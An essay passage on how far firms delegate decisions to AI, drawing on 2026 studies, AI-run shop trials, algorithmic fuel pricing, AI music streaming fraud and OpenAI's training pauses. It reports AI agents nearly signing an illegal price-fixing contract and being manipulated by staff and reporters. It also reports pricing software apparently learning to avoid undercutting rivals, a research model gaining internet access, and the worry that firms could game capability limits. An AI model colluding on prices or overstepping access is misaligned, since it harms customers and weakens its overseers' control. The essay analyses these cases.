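AI is less common elsewhere. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. A firm counts as a user whether AI transcribes its meetings or runs its warehouse, so surveys like this one measure how widely AI has spread, not how much firms let it decide.

For *Working with AI*, a report published in November 2026, Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American firms that use Claude and looked at nearly 300 uses. AI had raised the quantity or quality of work in 55% of cases, according to Inc. Russia. In 19%, the firm had no clear benefit yet, and in about a quarter of those, checking the output had used up the time saved. Interviewees complained most often about the amount of material people had to check, which they mentioned 49 times. They mentioned regulators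 only four times.

One of the firms hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring for a team that processed applications. Its employees kept spending over ten minutes checking each application, although two minutes would have been enough. At a wage of, say, $30 an hour, each check would cost over $5 instead of $1. Whether review pays for itself can therefore depend on what reviewers think will happen to their jobs if they work faster.

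At another firm, managers withdrew an AI agent because staff resisted it. The handover was revocable, and the employees still knew how to do the work. Few firms had handed over enough work to lose that knowledge. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two firms said AI had completely replaced a role and somebody had lost their job as a result. In July, Fortune (2026) reported another Anthropic analysis, which found no occupation in which Claude handled every task.

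The firms weren't a representative sample. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* points out that the study left out companies that had tried Claude and given up on it, so the study probably understates how often firms take decisions back from AI. The study also can't show whether firms that delegated less lost customers to those that delegated more.

### A fridge, a newsroom and a shop

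Trials in which an AI runs a whole business show more clearly which decisions it can handle. Andon Labs took part in all the trials below.

| Trial | What the AI decided | Result | What people kept or took back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase (2025) | Stock, prices, when to reorder | Lost money | Supplying the goods and filling the fridge |
| Office shops in three cities, second phase (2025) | The same, with a second AI as chief executive | Loss-making weeks became rare | Approval of purchases; an illegal contract; the choice of chief executive |
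| Andon Market (2026) | Stock, prices, hiring, shifts | Nearly $40,000 of its $100,000 gone after five months | A dismissal; compliance with labour law |

The office shop, Project Vend, began as a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic found that Claude was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers.

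For the second phase, the shopkeeper got newer models, better software and a rule that it must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The AI chief executive was less useful. It was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a small real-world example of why one AI may be a poor check on another.

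People still had to step in. The two agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, another employee convinced the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. The shopkeeper then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. The people running the experiment had to take the position back. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried harder and did more damage. They persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

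Luna's shop hasn't done well either. After five months, a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 was left, and it had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put the loss at $62,000 a month earlier, which may be a confusion with the amount remaining.)

The true loss is probably bigger. On these figures the shop has spent about $60,000, including $37,500 on five months' rent at $7,500 a month and about $20,000 on the AI. That leaves about $2,500 for stock, fittings and staff wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from another account.

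Sales may be poor partly because Luna charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. As expected under the preference argument, Luna's control of the shop's operations gives it no power over customers, who can buy the book elsewhere. The shop can keep overcharging only because its owners are willing to pay for the experiment, which they plan to continue for the full three years of the lease.

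Luna is also a very lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to look for its policies and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

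Saying that the AI fired somebody on its own would overstate its independence. Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary and is the workers' legal employer, and a monitoring system alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. So revocability is high, as it seemed to be when the shop opened, but it depends on people whose time doesn't appear in the shop's accounts. One employee told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgets things.

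None of this suggests that AI shopkeepers will soon drive human ones out of business, but the office shop improved within months, and neither business has had to survive on its profits. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in other tests. If that holds in real shops, owners under pressure from rivals might choose one of those models even if they dislike how it treats staff.

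### Petrol stations

Pricing software is an older example of delegation under real competition. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, which could easily buy such software from about 2017. The stations' owners kept their businesses and let the software set only the pump price.

German stations have to report every price change to the authorities, but not how they set prices. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, such as those that began to change prices more often and react faster to rivals. These stations might differ from others in ways that also affect profits, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt the software.

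They found that stations with no nearby competitor earned no higher margins (the price minus what the station pays for the fuel) after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. In an early version of the study, from 2020, the rise was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted. For a station making 8 cents a litre, that would add a little over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank.

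If the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay, a station without competitors would have gained from it. The pattern fits better with programs that had learned not to undercut each other. Sales still depended on drivers wanting petrol, but the price also came to depend on which software a nearby competitor was using.

The study supports only part of the competition argument. Delegation spread and was profitable. But a station that adopted the software alone did not increase its margins, and a station that held out did not clearly suffer, so these firms did not have to delegate to avoid shrinking. Owners could presumably also have gone back to setting prices themselves without difficulty, but they had little reason to, because drivers were the ones losing money.

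### Songs without listeners

AI has made music almost free to produce. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). These tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams.

This is good evidence for the preference argument. Software can make a song for next to nothing, but that doesn't make anyone listen to it, and people still overwhelmingly play music by human musicians. If economic value depended on how much was produced, the value in music would already come largely from AI.

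The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. The uploads are all new, while the streams include older favourites, and most new songs by unknown human musicians also get few listeners. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects a choice by the company, which controls much of what its customers hear.

In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. If AI tracks get 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fake, real people listening to AI tracks account for only 0.3% of all streams.

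The fraud works because streaming services usually divide subscription money according to how often people play each song. Suppose subscribers pay €1 million into a pool and play 100 million songs, so each play earns a cent. A fraudster uploads some AI-generated tracks and uses software to play them a million times. If nobody notices, he collects about €9,900, or 1/101 of the pool, and other musicians lose the same amount. If he used a hundred subscriptions at €12 each to generate the plays, they would cost him €1,200.

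The software's million plays look like demand from listeners, but the software isn't a final buyer, because it doesn't want music and has no money of its own. The fraudster buys the fake plays as an input, so this is derived demand. The money he is after came from human subscribers who wanted something else. Software can pass for a buyer here because an extra play is free. If each play cost a cent, he would have to spend €10,000 to get back at most €10,000, and the scheme would be pointless.

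The fraud shows how human purchasing power can be misdirected without anyone's wants changing or any AI system owning anything, but not that an economy can run on non-human wants. Deezer has to recognise the fake plays to stop the payments. If it couldn't, its figures would make songs nobody had heard look popular to musicians.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI held back on its own twice in 2026, although the competition argument also assumes that firms find this hard. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

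These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without collapsing, but not that it could stop for long. If rivals' models double in ability every four months by some measure, a company that pauses for 11 days falls about 6% behind and may catch up. After a year's pause, its rivals' models would be eight times as capable as its own by that measure. OpenAI's pauses applied to research and not to the products it sells, so its customers had no immediate reason to leave.

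OpenAI's account also describes a system that can stop the output of models in a training or research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This makes it easy to stop a single job, but it doesn't show whether the company could continue its research for long without AI.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that could slow down alone without losing much would have less need of such an agreement. The proposal therefore suggests that OpenAI feels the pressure Critch described among his boards, each of which would keep its meetings if the others did. The proposal might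 also appeal to a company that only wanted its competitors to slow down.

The agreement could work only if companies could measure what they were limiting. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but objected to using perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This is the problem Christiano described with easily measured goals, except that the companies would be gaming a limit on themselves. By early December they had not reached an agreement, so it was too early to tell whether any of them would give up a lead to honor one.

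### Data centres on the ballot

People can also restrain AI companies from outside the market. On 3 November 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

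Ben and Ana had an equal say in these votes. A company that can outbid everyone in town for land and electricity may still be unable to build there if the residents vote against it. Murphy made a similar point about the owners of iron ore, whose consent the robots would need. But voters don't have to own the land to withhold consent, so this kind of power could survive even if people's share of wealth became small.

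But the opponents were mostly worried about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. Letting AI make a company's decisions has no such visible effect on the neighbours, so the votes don't show that people would stop it. The votes also can't show how much computing capacity the country will end up with, because a developer rejected by one town can try the next. If enough towns refuse, data-centre rents will rise, and developers can then afford to offer more to any town still willing to have them.
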